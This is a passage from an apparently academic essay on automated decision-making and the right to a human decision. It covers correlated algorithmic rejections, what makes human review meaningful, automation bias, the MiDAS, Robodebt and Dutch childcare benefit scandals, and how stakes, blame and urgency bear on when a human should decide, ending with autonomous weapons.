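Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, tested the theory on the pymetrics records, which cover about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers. Among people who applied for four positions, the software recommended against 10 percent for all four, and among those who applied for ten, it recommended against 4 percent for all ten. Both figures are higher than independent decisions would produce. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models. Every applicant passed at least 52, so the software did not shut anyone out completely. But people would have to apply for 25 positions each before fewer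 than one in a thousand were rejected from all of them. If the decisions were independent, 10 would be enough.

Some of this pattern might appear without shared software, because weaker applicants tend to fail wherever they apply. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies, and the rejections in that experiment looked independent. But those researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the comparison does not show how often separate employers would all have rejected the same real applicant. Bommasani and colleagues also did not measure whether the games predict good work, so the rejections may or may not have been arbitrary.

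The same records show that a threatened right is easy to miss. Overall, the software recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white ones, a gap too small to fail the usual American test for discrimination. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants. A rejected applicant who saw only her own result could not have detected the disparity.

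### How small refusals add up

Suppose a town has five banks, none of which owes anyone an account, and each turns away 10 percent of applicants. If the banks decide independently, only one applicant in 100,000 will be turned away by all five, but if they use the same score, one in ten will be.

Banks refuse an account to a woman whose score is low because she has moved house four times in two years. A phone company uses the same score to deny her a contract, and a letting agency uses it to deny her a flat. Each company may choose its customers, and each can tell her to try elsewhere. But the benefits agency pays disability benefit only into a bank account, confirms claims by phone and sends its letters to a fixed address. She meets every condition for the benefit but cannot collect it, even though nobody decided to deny it to her.

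None of these refusals threatens a right on its own, so defenders of the permissive view have to consider what a refusal does in combination with others. Oddly, this means that a bank needs a better justification when its competitors buy the same score, even though its own behaviour hasn't changed.

The duty may lie elsewhere. The agency owes her the benefit, so it should find another way to pay her. The company that supplies the score can also determine who in the town gets an account at all, a power no bank had before. Stone and Mittelstadt read Himmelreich's *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) as claiming that AI creates no new need for legitimation, because institutions use it within systems that were already coercive. They reply that a new relation of power needs legitimation however coercive the old system was. This reply applies to the supplier, whose power over applicants is new even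 though each bank's is old.

Requiring a human decision would help her only if the humans disagreed. Five bank clerks who all followed the score would all refuse her. Creel and Hellman propose a remedy that needs no clerks, in which software picks at random, for each decision, among models that are equally accurate overall but make mistakes about different people. If ten applicants out of 1,000 are well qualified, one model might miss only Juan and another only Alice. Picking between these models at random would give both applicants a chance with some employers, with little or no loss of accuracy. This would do less for the woman in the town if every accurate model counted moving house against her.

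A fully automated decision may make a person less free even when it threatens none of their rights. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 special issue of the Hungarian Philosophical Review, Zsolt Kapelner imagines a scientist who implants a chip in your brain that chooses your career at random. Kapelner thinks this makes you less free because your wishes no longer matter, even though nobody else's have replaced them. He uses the example to criticise government run entirely by algorithms, which could protect everyone's individual liberties while leaving citizens no say.

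Defenders of the permissive view could answer that citizens have a right to a say in government, so a right is at stake. They cannot say the same about the banks, because customers have no right to set a bank's policy. If the woman could raise her score by staying at one address for a year, her choices would still affect her chances of getting an account. But if the score depends on facts she cannot change, nothing she does will get her an account at any of the five banks, and her position is fairly similar to that of the person with the chip.

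## Whether a human reviewer makes the decision legitimate

Where a right is at stake, an institution can keep its software and add a person to check the results. Legislators like this arrangement because it seems to combine the consistency of software with an official's judgement, and it gives people somebody to hold responsible. But adding a reviewer doesn't necessarily satisfy premise 2, which requires a moral agent to consider the case, because a person can check the software's output without doing so.

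### What makes a review meaningful

Meaningful human review is review by someone with the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different result. A signature doesn't show that the reviewer had any of these. Suppose an official has to review 200 proposed terminations of disability benefits in a seven-hour day. She may be an expert with full power to reject any of them, but she has about two minutes for each, which is too little to read a medical file. A colleague who has a whole afternoon for each claimant can't review the decision meaningfully either if his screen shows only a name and a score.

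Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policies calling for "meaningful" oversight define it in largely the same way. The reviewer should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the other relevant information. But none of the policies provides a way to test whether a particular reviewer does this.

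The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines meaningful oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. By that definition, a reviewer who reads every file closely and agrees with software that happened to be right has not provided meaningful oversight, even though a person considered each claimant's case. But overturning every refusal of a claimant over 60 might improve the decisions without anyone's case being considered. It is better to ask separately whether a review is meaningful and whether it makes decisions more accurate, because defenders of answerability care mainly about meaningful review and Huq about accuracy.

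We also can't tell whether a reviewer is a rubber stamp just from how often they agree with the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises doubts about whether the officers were using their own judgement. That may be so, but if the program was right 95 percent of the time, reviewers who made no mistakes would have agreed with it just as often.

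A better test is to include cases with known right answers among those the reviewers check. Airport security already does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of luggage, then immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits agency could do the same with invented claims that the software has wrongly refused.

### Real and apparent involvement

People affected by a decision usually cannot see how much a human contributed to it. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) therefore distinguishes whether a human is involved from whether one appears to be. It counts a human as involved only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases, which excludes the system's programmers.

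| | A human has influence | No human has influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | Manifest humanity | Skeuomorphic humanity |
| **No human appears to be involved** | Faux automation | Full automation |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that imitates an older object, such as the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues illustrate skeuomorphic humanity with a clerk at a Connecticut motor vehicle office who turned away drivers whose insurance cards were on their phones instead of on paper. The clerk had no power to make an exception. A driver might spend half an hour pleading with the clerk, though they would know it was useless to plead with a computer. The same mistake could do more harm to a benefits claimant if the deadline for a real appeal passes while she pleads with a powerless clerk.

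Faux automation misleads people in the opposite direction. Social media users who believe that an algorithm removed their post may demand human review when a human removed it in the first place. Google's Duplex, an assistant that booked restaurant tables by phone, caused both kinds of confusion. It imitated a human voice, and Google admitted in 2019 that humans started about a quarter of its calls.

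Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also worry about democracy, because voters cannot decide whether they want software to make a certain kind of decision if they cannot tell whether it already does. Token reviewers make this worse by reassuring people, as they did in the experiments where a judge barely scrutinised an algorithm's recommendation.

Having a person tell someone about a decision can be worthwhile even if that person has no power to change it. Many people think a person should deliver terrible news. One family was upset when a doctor told a patient over a hospital robot's video link that he was dying. The doctor was human, so their complaint was about how they received the news, not who made the diagnosis. An agency could likewise have software decide and a trained member of staff phone the claimant. This would be kinder than a letter, and honest as long as the caller admitted that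 they could not change the result, but it would not satisfy premise 2.

The table leaves out differences of degree, as Brennan-Marquez and colleagues acknowledge. Under their definition, someone who only moves cases up or down a queue is involved. That person may affect how soon a claimant hears from the agency without considering whether she should lose her benefit.

### Three benefit systems

Three scandals are often cited as proof that governments need humans to check their software. In each, it helps to ask what would have happened if a competent official had reviewed every case and nothing else had changed.

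Michigan comes closest to full automation. According to Government Technology, the state's unemployment agency let a program called MiDAS make fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases going back to 2007. The television station FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

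Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed its fraud findings, which it put at roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Reviewers began with 22,427 cases that the computer had handled alone and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). Staff had been involved in about 28,000 other cases. The Associated Press reported in May 2017 that the agency had reviewed about half of those and reversed 44 percent.

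The error rate was about half as high when humans were involved, but their involvement may not explain the difference, because nobody assigned the cases at random. The agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) mentions that the second group also involved contact with the claimant, so these may have been people who answered their letters, or against whom the evidence was already stronger. The half not yet reviewed may also have been different. Even if staff did help, they still left about 6,000 wrong findings among the roughly 14,000 that the agency had rechecked.

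A human reviewer might have caught the mistake in the case of a claimant named Martin, which Northern Express reported in 2025. She had a part-time job that paid her every two weeks. The agency wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment in half. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week, the numbers did not match, and MiDAS classified the discrepancy as fraud. An official who compared the two totals for a month could probably have seen what had happened. Martin needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

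The lack of human review did real harm in Michigan, but the agency made other mistakes too. A mismatch between two records is weak evidence that somebody lied. If MiDAS had asked Martin how she had worked out her earnings, she could have explained, and no official would have been needed. She also had to defend herself without knowing the grounds for the accusation. The state's auditor told the agency to explain better why it was accusing people, which it could have done with or without human reviewers. The agency eventually owed $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud*.

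Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, had a worse problem than Michigan's system, which treated Martin's averaging as fraud, because the Australian government did the averaging itself and billed people based on the result. Its software compared the income that people on benefits had reported to the social security agency with their tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often gave only a yearly total, so the software spread the total evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000.

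Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices. The EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, because managers set targets for the number of notices rather than their accuracy. With better incentives and access to the woman's payslips, a reviewer would have seen that she owed nothing. But the government had no legal authority to base a debt on averaged income alone, so an official who carefully applied the averaging rule to each file would have produced the same unlawful debts.

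The Federal Court of Australia judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put these debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. A debt could be unlawful even if the person did owe something, so these figures are not an error rate like Michigan's. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof, because people had to find old payslips to show that they did not owe the money. This harm is harder to separate from the lack of human involvement, because officials had previously obtained payroll records from employers, and the scheme saved their time by leaving the investigation to the people accused of owing money. A fully automated system could have requested the same records, but the government chose not to build one.

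The Dutch childcare benefits affair is a poor example of decisions made without humans. The tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. Not having Dutch nationality could raise the score, which the Dutch data protection authority condemned as discriminatory in 2020.

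Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs had to repay all the money they had received. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200 might owe the full €10,000. Officials applied this rule to tens of thousands of families, and the highest administrative court upheld it until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 blamed the government, parliament and the courts.

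A reviewer who knew why the model had flagged an application might have caught some of the discrimination. But officials also treated people unjustly without the model. In a 2014 case investigated by the Dutch ombudsman, they stopped the benefits of 232 families because they suspected the childminding agency those families used. The officials were making the same kind of inference as in the gatecrasher problem. Most of the harm in the Netherlands came from a harsh rule, and judges with plenty of time and authority had reviewed and approved it.

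### How well reviewers catch mistakes

Even where the rule is sound, a human reviewer is useful only if they can tell when the software has made a mistake. Green examined 41 policies from around the world that rely on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and 7 call for meaningful human involvement. He found that the policies rarely cite evidence that people can oversee software effectively. He reads the research as showing that people mostly cannot, because they accept the software's mistakes and also overrule it when it is right.

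The tendency to defer is called automation bias. During trials of live facial recognition in London, police officers judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The bias affects experts too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their level of experience.

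Green cites evidence from several places that American judges, by contrast, frequently reject a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The judges clearly have the authority to overrule the tool and are willing to use it, but their reviews tend to make decisions worse.

Explanations help reviewers less than one might expect. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations did the most damage when they came with an easily understood explanation. Green mentions other studies in which people trusted a recommendation more because of an explanation that had nothing to do with how the software worked. Today's language models can produce much more convincing explanations than the tools in these experiments, which may make reviewers defer even more.

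*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) gives a reason why a conscientious reviewer cannot make up for an opaque tool. To give a prediction the right weight, she has to know which factors are already included in it. Suppose a defendant has a high risk score and was first arrested at 14. Unless the judge knows whether the score already includes the early arrest, she may count it twice or leave it out. When the formula is a trade secret, she can only guess, however long she spends on the file.

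People can also fail to benefit from extra information. In a study published in 1943, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared a formula's predictions of the grades of 162 new college students with those of counsellors. The formula used only the students' school rank and aptitude test scores, while the counsellors also had interviews and personality tests. The formula did slightly better, because the counsellors gave too much weight to school rank and aptitude scores and used the other information inconsistently.

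A human reviewer may not correct a biased program, because her aims matter as much as her skill. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments, summarised by the EDPS, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some saw recommendations from a program designed to reduce bias, some from a program without that feature, and others saw none. The participants were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

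Some evidence is more encouraging. Green notes an evaluation of software that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff overrode many of the software's errors, perhaps because they also knew what the caller had alleged. This fits the idea that reviewers help most when they have information the software lacks, but it gives little support for using reviewers who see only the software's output.

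### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose an agency's software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000. She corrects 40 percent of the wrong decisions, which is 20, but also overturns 4 percent of the 950 right ones, which is 38. She missed 30 errors and introduced 38, so her review raised the total from 50 to 68.

The reviewer has some skill, since she is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. But the software makes 19 right decisions for every wrong one, so she would have to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn the wrong ones to reduce errors. In general, if the software's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer overturns a share *c* of wrong decisions and a share *w* of right ones, she reduces errors only if *c*/*w* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

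Here is what the same reviewer would do to software of different quality.

| Wrong decisions out of 1,000 | Wrong decisions she corrects | Right decisions she overturns | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 39 | 51 |
| 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 200 | 80 | 32 | 152 |
| 500 | 200 | 20 | 320 |

She helps if the software gets more than about 91 decisions in 1,000 wrong, and does harm if it gets fewer wrong. Someone like her would have been very useful in Michigan. But as software improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same eventually causes more mistakes than she corrects. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noticed this problem in factories and cockpits, where companies installed automatic systems because they did the job better than the operators, then asked the operators to check the systems' work.

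The agency might not notice the problem. Our reviewer overturns 58 decisions in total and a perfect reviewer would overturn 50, so anyone who judged her by how often she disagreed with the software would think she was doing well.

The total number of errors also doesn't show who suffers from them. If all 1,000 decisions were refusals of a disability benefit, the reviewer gives 20 people money they were owed and 38 people money they were not. Someone who thinks wrongful refusals are much worse than overpayments should be glad of her work, even though she increased the number of errors. If the 1,000 decisions were approvals, she stops 20 improper payments and takes the benefit away from 38 people whom the software had correctly approved. This supports letting software approve claims without review and sending only the refusals to officials.

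### Improving the review

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from an interdisciplinary study by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the decision, the freedom to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning that they are trying to protect the people affected. Any one of these can be missing. The staff who processed Robodebt notices could have stopped them, according to the EDPS, but were trying to meet their targets. In Poland, a program used between 2014 and 2019 sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Job-centre advisers were supposed to be able to change the category, but some managers discouraged or forbade it.

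Many of the EDPS's practical suggestions follow from these conditions. Agencies should give reviewers enough time, show them examples of the software's failures during training, and not punish them for disagreeing with it. Reviewers can also write down their own view before they see the software's output, which makes it harder to defer to it without thinking. Green agrees that this has improved results in experiments, but he doubts that any training can remove automation bias completely.

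Another suggestion is to have two people review each case without seeing each other's answers. Suppose the agency in the invented example overturns a decision only if both reviewers want to. If their mistakes are independent, they will correct 16 percent of the wrong decisions, which is 8, and overturn only 0.16 percent of the right ones, which is between 1 and 2. Errors fall from 50 to about 44. If either reviewer could overturn a decision alone, errors would rise to about 93. Requiring two reviewers to agree can therefore make a harmful process mildly useful, but it doubles the cost of review, and 42 of the 50 people whom the software wronged still get no help. The benefit would also be smaller in practice, because whatever misleads one reviewer will often mislead the other.

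Green thinks better review cannot be the main answer, partly because human review lets the people who supply or choose software blame the staff who have to use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a mistaken facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. This is the reverse of agency laundering, in which officials shift responsibility onto software.

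He proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for automation and that the algorithm is reliable enough for it. If people are to supervise the software, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so. Researchers could test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would do the work. The agency would publish its case, and a democratic body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments cannot use it until the city council has discussed a public report and agreed.

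This approach targets the faults that reviewers of individual cases could not fix. Anyone preparing a public justification for Robodebt would have had to say what law allowed the government to average people's incomes. But democratic approval offers less protection when the public wants harsh treatment. Dutch politicians of several parties had demanded a crackdown on benefit fraud, so parliament might well have approved the risk model.

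Jeremias Adams-Prassl, the Oxford law professor who believes the right to a human decision has failed, wants to spread human involvement across the life of a system. In *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025), he describes humans "before the loop", who help shape the system; "after the loop", who hear challenges to individual decisions; and "above the loop", who regularly review its overall effects. He developed these ideas for software that manages workers. The telecoms company BT, for example, consulted its repair engineers when it built a program to assign their jobs, and they kept some say over their schedules.

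Reviewing a system's decisions together can reveal patterns that no individual would see. For example, someone with everybody's records can check whether promotion software keeps passing over women, which a worker denied a promotion can't tell from her own result. In *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), Adams-Prassl recommends annual impact assessments and giving workers' representatives information about the systems in use.

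He would still require a human in the loop, but only for dismissals. He and his colleagues reasoned in 2023 that dismissal does unique harm and that a narrow rule is more likely to work. If managers had to approve every shift change and bonus, they would soon approve everything without reading it. The narrow rule is a sensible response to the evidence on reviewers, but it gives up a general right to a human decision. Software could cut a worker's pay in half, and she could only challenge the decision afterwards.

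### Review on request

Tasioulas's argument requires someone who can answer for each decision. Human involvement before and above the loop provides someone who can answer only for the system, so among Adams-Prassl's alternatives to a human in the loop, only review after the loop could meet this requirement. Many legislators have also chosen this kind of review. Green found that 12 of the laws restricting fully automated decisions let people ask for a human afterwards.

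Suppose software ends a woman's disability benefit and she asks for a review. An official reads her file from the beginning, listens to her, and concludes that she can work. He has made that judgement himself, so she can hold him accountable for it. But if he checks only that the software followed its usual procedure, he can answer only for that check, and nobody can answer for the finding that she can work. The argument from answerability therefore requires the official to make a fresh decision, ideally before seeing the software's reasons.

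Even when a human reviewer decides the case afresh, the decision comes late. If the agency stops paying a claimant as soon as the software decides, she may lose her flat before anyone takes responsibility. Martin waited a year and a half. An agency could avoid this by continuing to pay until the review is over, though it would sometimes pay people who turn out not to qualify.

When review is available only on request, the main difficulty is that some people never ask for it. Suppose that only 10 of the 50 people whom the software wrongly refused request a review, and the reviewer corrects 40 percent of those decisions. That leaves 46 people without their benefit. Green objects that a right to request review puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and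 AI Act*, adds that those who do ask cannot influence how good their reviewer is.

One reply is that these people had the chance of a human decision and did not take it. We accept this elsewhere. A driver who pays a speeding fine does not usually complain that no magistrate considered the case, and courts routinely rule against people who ignore a claim. If the right to a human decision belongs to the decision subject, she can give it up by doing nothing, but only if she knew that software had decided, understood why, and was able to respond. People who receive a disability benefit are often too ill to deal with a pile of letters, so the agency would have to phone or visit them before treating silence as consent.

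Read strictly, premise 2 rules out even review on request, because no moral agent considers the cases of people who don't ask for it. Tasioulas's position is more flexible, since he defends even imperfect human judges because they make answerability possible. A well-run system of review on request also makes answerability possible for anyone who wants it. Someone who accepts his defence would need another reason to reject such a system, at least if the reviewing official has the time and power to change the result.

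## How stakes and context change the answer

No agency has the resources for a meaningful human review of every case, and careless reviewers can worsen the decisions of good software. Institutions therefore have to choose which decisions a person reviews. Lobel thinks the less important decisions may need human review more than the most important ones, which lawmakers usually prioritize.

### Lobel's puzzle

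Errors do more damage when the stakes are high, so if software makes fewer errors than people, it does the most good in high-stakes decisions. Yet laws tend to require a human for these decisions. Lobel complains that legislators have proposed hundreds of ways to restrict AI and virtually none to require it where it works better. She wants people to have a right to demand automation where it outperforms humans, and institutions to have a duty to provide it.

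Aviation already works this way. Airliners may fly with only 1,000 feet between them vertically, provided that their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Pilots give up the controls when a small mistake would be most dangerous. In 2023, by contrast, California legislators tried to require a human safety driver in self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed the bill. Lobel agrees with him that a driver who overrides the software could make a truck less safe. But some of her evidence is weaker than she suggests. She cites an official estimate that human error causes 94 percent of serious crashes, which doesn't show how many crashes software would prevent, because software makes its own mistakes.

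Lobel would compare humans and machines on six points: performance, access, transparency, how easily people can trace failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. These cover how well a decision-maker works and what happens when it fails, but not whether people have a claim that a moral agent judge their case. Le Moli (2022), in *AI vs Human Dignity*, takes the opposite view, that dignity can legally require a human even when the human does worse. But many of Le Moli's examples, such as cameras in changing rooms and employers who collect health data, are about intrusive surveillance. They would be just as objectionable if a person reviewed the footage or data, so they do little to show who should decide.

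High stakes can raise the cost of an error, the importance of being judged by an agent, or both. Suppose that a human's error rate is higher than a machine's by *d*, that an error costs *C*, and that a human decision is worth *V* to the person affected. The value of a human decision outweighs its extra errors only if *V* is greater than *d* × *C*. With the gap of 2 percentage points from the earlier benefits example, *V* had to exceed £100 for a £5,000 loss, but would have to exceed only £2 for a £100 fine. Higher stakes therefore strengthen the case for a human only if *V* rises faster than *C*. If *V* rises in proportion to *C*, the answer stays the same, and if *V* doesn't change, the case for the machine becomes stronger.

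When software reads a scan for cancer, a mistake may kill the patient, but reading the scan involves no judgment about what she deserves or what others owe her. A mistaken prison sentence takes years of someone's life, and the court is also holding that person responsible for a crime. Lobel's argument is therefore strong for reading scans but incomplete for sentencing.

### What matters besides severity

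The severity of an error also depends on its type. Orwat and colleagues point out that in medicine, missing an illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm, whereas in criminal law, convicting an innocent person is usually worse than acquitting a guilty one. A hospital that can have humans check only some of its software's results might therefore check the scans marked as healthy, while a court should check the cases in which its software would convict.

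If an institution can completely undo a decision, software can decide first and a person can review the case later. A wrongly fined motorist can get a refund, but nobody can give back a month in jail or the care that a disabled person went without. Irreversible harm also makes accuracy more valuable, which favors software where it is more accurate than people. Reversibility therefore helps more in deciding when a person should get involved than whether one should.

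Discretion strengthens the case for a human more directly. In a 2013 United Nations report on lethal robots, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns observed that people mostly let machines decide when the task is mechanical observation, as with line calls in sport, but not when a decision needs far-reaching value judgements, as in court. When a rule leaves most of the judgement to each case, someone responsible only for the rule cannot answer for the result. This matters less to someone who cares only about accuracy, because for them discretion mainly makes it harder to tell which decision-maker is better.

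An agency might demand £500 from a claimant because it overpaid her by mistake, or because it accuses her of fraud. The accusation blames her, and blame seems to need somebody who does the blaming. Susienka argues that holding one another responsible is part of how people recognise each other as moral agents. So a decision that expresses blame calls for a human even when the sum is small. Detention before trial involves high stakes without blame, since the defendant loses his liberty although the law presumes him innocent.

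People who can go elsewhere, as borrowers usually can and benefits claimants cannot, need less protection of every kind. Having no alternative strengthens a person's claim to an accurate decision as much as their claim to a human one, so it is not by itself a reason to put either claim first.

The decision-maker's relationship to the person can create duties that a stranger would not have. Doctors have duties of care to their own patients, and judges have duties of justice and respect to the defendants before them. Susienka thinks a judge who hands the decision to software, or reports its output without endorsing it, fails in a personal duty to the defendant. A bank that has never met an applicant has no such duty.

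A duty of care can also favour using a machine. A doctor who ignored a program more accurate than she was, to keep the diagnosis personal, would be failing her patient. She can use the program to find the disease, decide with the patient what to do about it, and take responsibility for the plan. A judge cannot divide the work as easily, because deciding what a defendant deserves is a large part of the job.

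Urgency favours using a machine when a person could not consider the case in time. Susienka treats self-driving cars and autonomous weapons separately, partly because people on the spot often cannot retake control effectively. Delay is different because a person could decide the case but is busy. It harms a new claimant who gets nothing while she waits, but not someone whose benefit continues until an official decides. Susienka accepts that software may sometimes be better than a long delay, but warns that relying on software gives institutions less reason to hire and train people for the work.

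### The five cases compared

| | Film recommendation | Speeding fine | Loan refusal | End of disability benefit | Detention before trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | Trivial | Low | Moderate to high | High | Very high |
| **Reversible** | Yes | Yes, by refund | Partly | Money yes, missed care no | No |
| **Discretion** | No rule to apply | Very little | Some | A lot | A lot |
| **Expresses blame** | No | Mildly | No | Only if the agency alleges fraud | Not officially |
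| **Can go elsewhere** | Yes | No | Usually | No | No |
| **Relationship** | Company and customer | State and citizen | Company and customer | State and dependent citizen | Judge and defendant |
| **Urgency** | None | None | Low | Low | Hours or days |
| **Cost of delay** | None | Low | May lose the house | Low if payments continue | More time in jail |
| **Human involvement** | None | Review on request | Review on request | Official decides before payments stop | Judge decides promptly |

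The rows do not add up to a score. Being refused a mortgage can change a life far more than a speeding fine does, but a refusal doesn't accuse the applicant of wrongdoing, and the applicant can usually try another lender. The higher stakes are a reason to test lending software more thoroughly than a speed camera, not to have a person decide every application.

In detention decisions, the discretion involved and the judge's duties are reasons to have a human decide, but the danger to possible victims is a reason to use whichever predicts best, human or model. Courts could let a good model estimate the risk and leave the judge to decide whether a risk of that size justifies jail. This would work only if the judge actually considered that question instead of simply adopting the model's score.

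### Braking, aid and small debts

If a child runs into the road and a driver takes a second and a half to react, a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 20 metres before the driver brakes. Software that brakes sooner may save the child's life. Although the stakes are very high, automatic braking doesn't involve judging the child, and it protects a right rather than overriding one. Requiring a human to decide would reduce safety without giving anyone's case more consideration, because a driver has no time to consider it.

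The case changes if engineers program the car to choose whom to hit. Susienka cites critics of research that asked the public which victims a self-driving car should spare, including John Harris, who replied that a preference does not become moral because millions of people share it. But a driver in the same emergency would not weigh the victims' claims either. The objection is to ranking people in advance, and putting a human at the wheel would not answer it.

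Humanitarian aid is harder because the stakes are high, values are contested, and many people are waiting for help. According to *AllotNet*, official humanitarian aid fell by 35.8 percent in 2025, and agencies cannot set priorities manually on the scale they now need. Togo's Novissi programme used mobile-phone data to look for the poorest 29 percent. In a rural evaluation, it missed 53 percent of eligible households, while the government's alternative of choosing areas by location would have missed 55 to 67 percent. A formula based on household characteristics would have missed about 37 percent, but it needed a register that Togo did not have.

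If an agency's 20 interviewers each saw ten households a day, they would need 500 working days to reach 100,000 households, and by then the aid would be useless to many families. This delay is a reason to use software even though the stakes are high. *AllotNet*'s rule that software may queue cases but never reject anyone does not fully solve the problem, because households at the bottom of the queue get nothing once the money runs out. The agency could also debate the criteria in public and send its few interviewers to households that the software cannot assess, such as those without a phone.

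*The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes an online service that English courts already use for money claims. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and anyone dissatisfied can ask a judge to reconsider. The debt itself is not in dispute, and a judge can correct a bad instalment plan before it does much harm. The main danger is that someone who cannot afford the instalments may not know they can ask a judge to change them.

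Meliniotis argues that software should not settle disputed claims, because the state should enforce a ruling only if a human takes responsibility for it as their own judgement and the courts can supervise the process. He contrasts a contract that ties interest to the Bank of England's base rate with one that lets an AI system decide who wins a dispute. Anyone can look up the base rate, but the AI system would have to choose between rival arguments. On this view, a disputed debt of £200 needs a human more than an admitted debt of £9,000 does.

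Meliniotis would apply the rule even to two construction companies that had agreed in advance to accept the system's answer, although he would enforce a settlement they reached after reading it. This seems too strict. The companies could have chosen a human arbitrator, neither depends on the other for its daily needs, and they may value a quick answer more than one that a person is accountable for. His best reply is that they are also asking the state to use force to impose a result that nobody takes responsibility for.

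### Killing by machine

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A decision to kill is as severe and irreversible as any decision can be, so if high stakes were enough to require a human, autonomous weapons would be the clearest case.

In his United Nations report, Heyns accepted that such weapons might sometimes follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A frightened soldier may shoot first, whereas a robot can wait until someone fires at it. Heyns noted that there could then be an obligation to use the robots, which is Lobel's argument applied to war. But he asked whether letting a machine decide whom to kill might be inherently wrong even if it saved lives overall. If so, he thought, no level of technical competence could justify it. This objection rests on the belief that a human being must make the decision and take responsibility for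 each life lost, which machines cannot do because they "lack morality and mortality".

The philosopher Peter Asaro bases a similar conclusion on the laws of war. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, explains his reasoning with the guidelines on when a civilian becomes a legitimate target. The civilian's actions must be harmful enough, cause the harm directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. Nobody can apply these tests mechanically, so Asaro concludes that the law presupposes a human who deliberates. His argument shows that the decision requires judgement, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't exercise that judgement.

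Robert Sparrow looks for one in *Robots and respect*. He starts from Thomas Nagel's principle that, even in war, whatever we intentionally do to people must be aimed at them as subjects, who could recognise the attitude behind it. When a weapon picks its own target, there seems to be no such attitude. But Sparrow himself objects that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever sets it off. If those weapons are compatible with respect, an officer could presumably launch a robot with the same attitude, using it as a tool.

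Sparrow therefore turns to the attitude that using the robot expresses. Soldiers may kill their enemies in horrible ways but may not mutilate the corpses, because that would show contempt for the enemy's humanity. What counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and he takes public hostility to killer robots as evidence that people see using them as treating human beings like vermin. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against the weapons much weaker than critics might prefer. The case would weaken further if people got used to the weapons. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins also note in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a human kills a soldier.

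Civilians in a war zone might prefer accurate robots to badly trained young soldiers. Sparrow replies that this would hardly be consent, since the attacking army lets them choose only between two dangers. He is right that their preference does not authorise the attack, but it is still a reason to use the weapon that would kill fewer of them.

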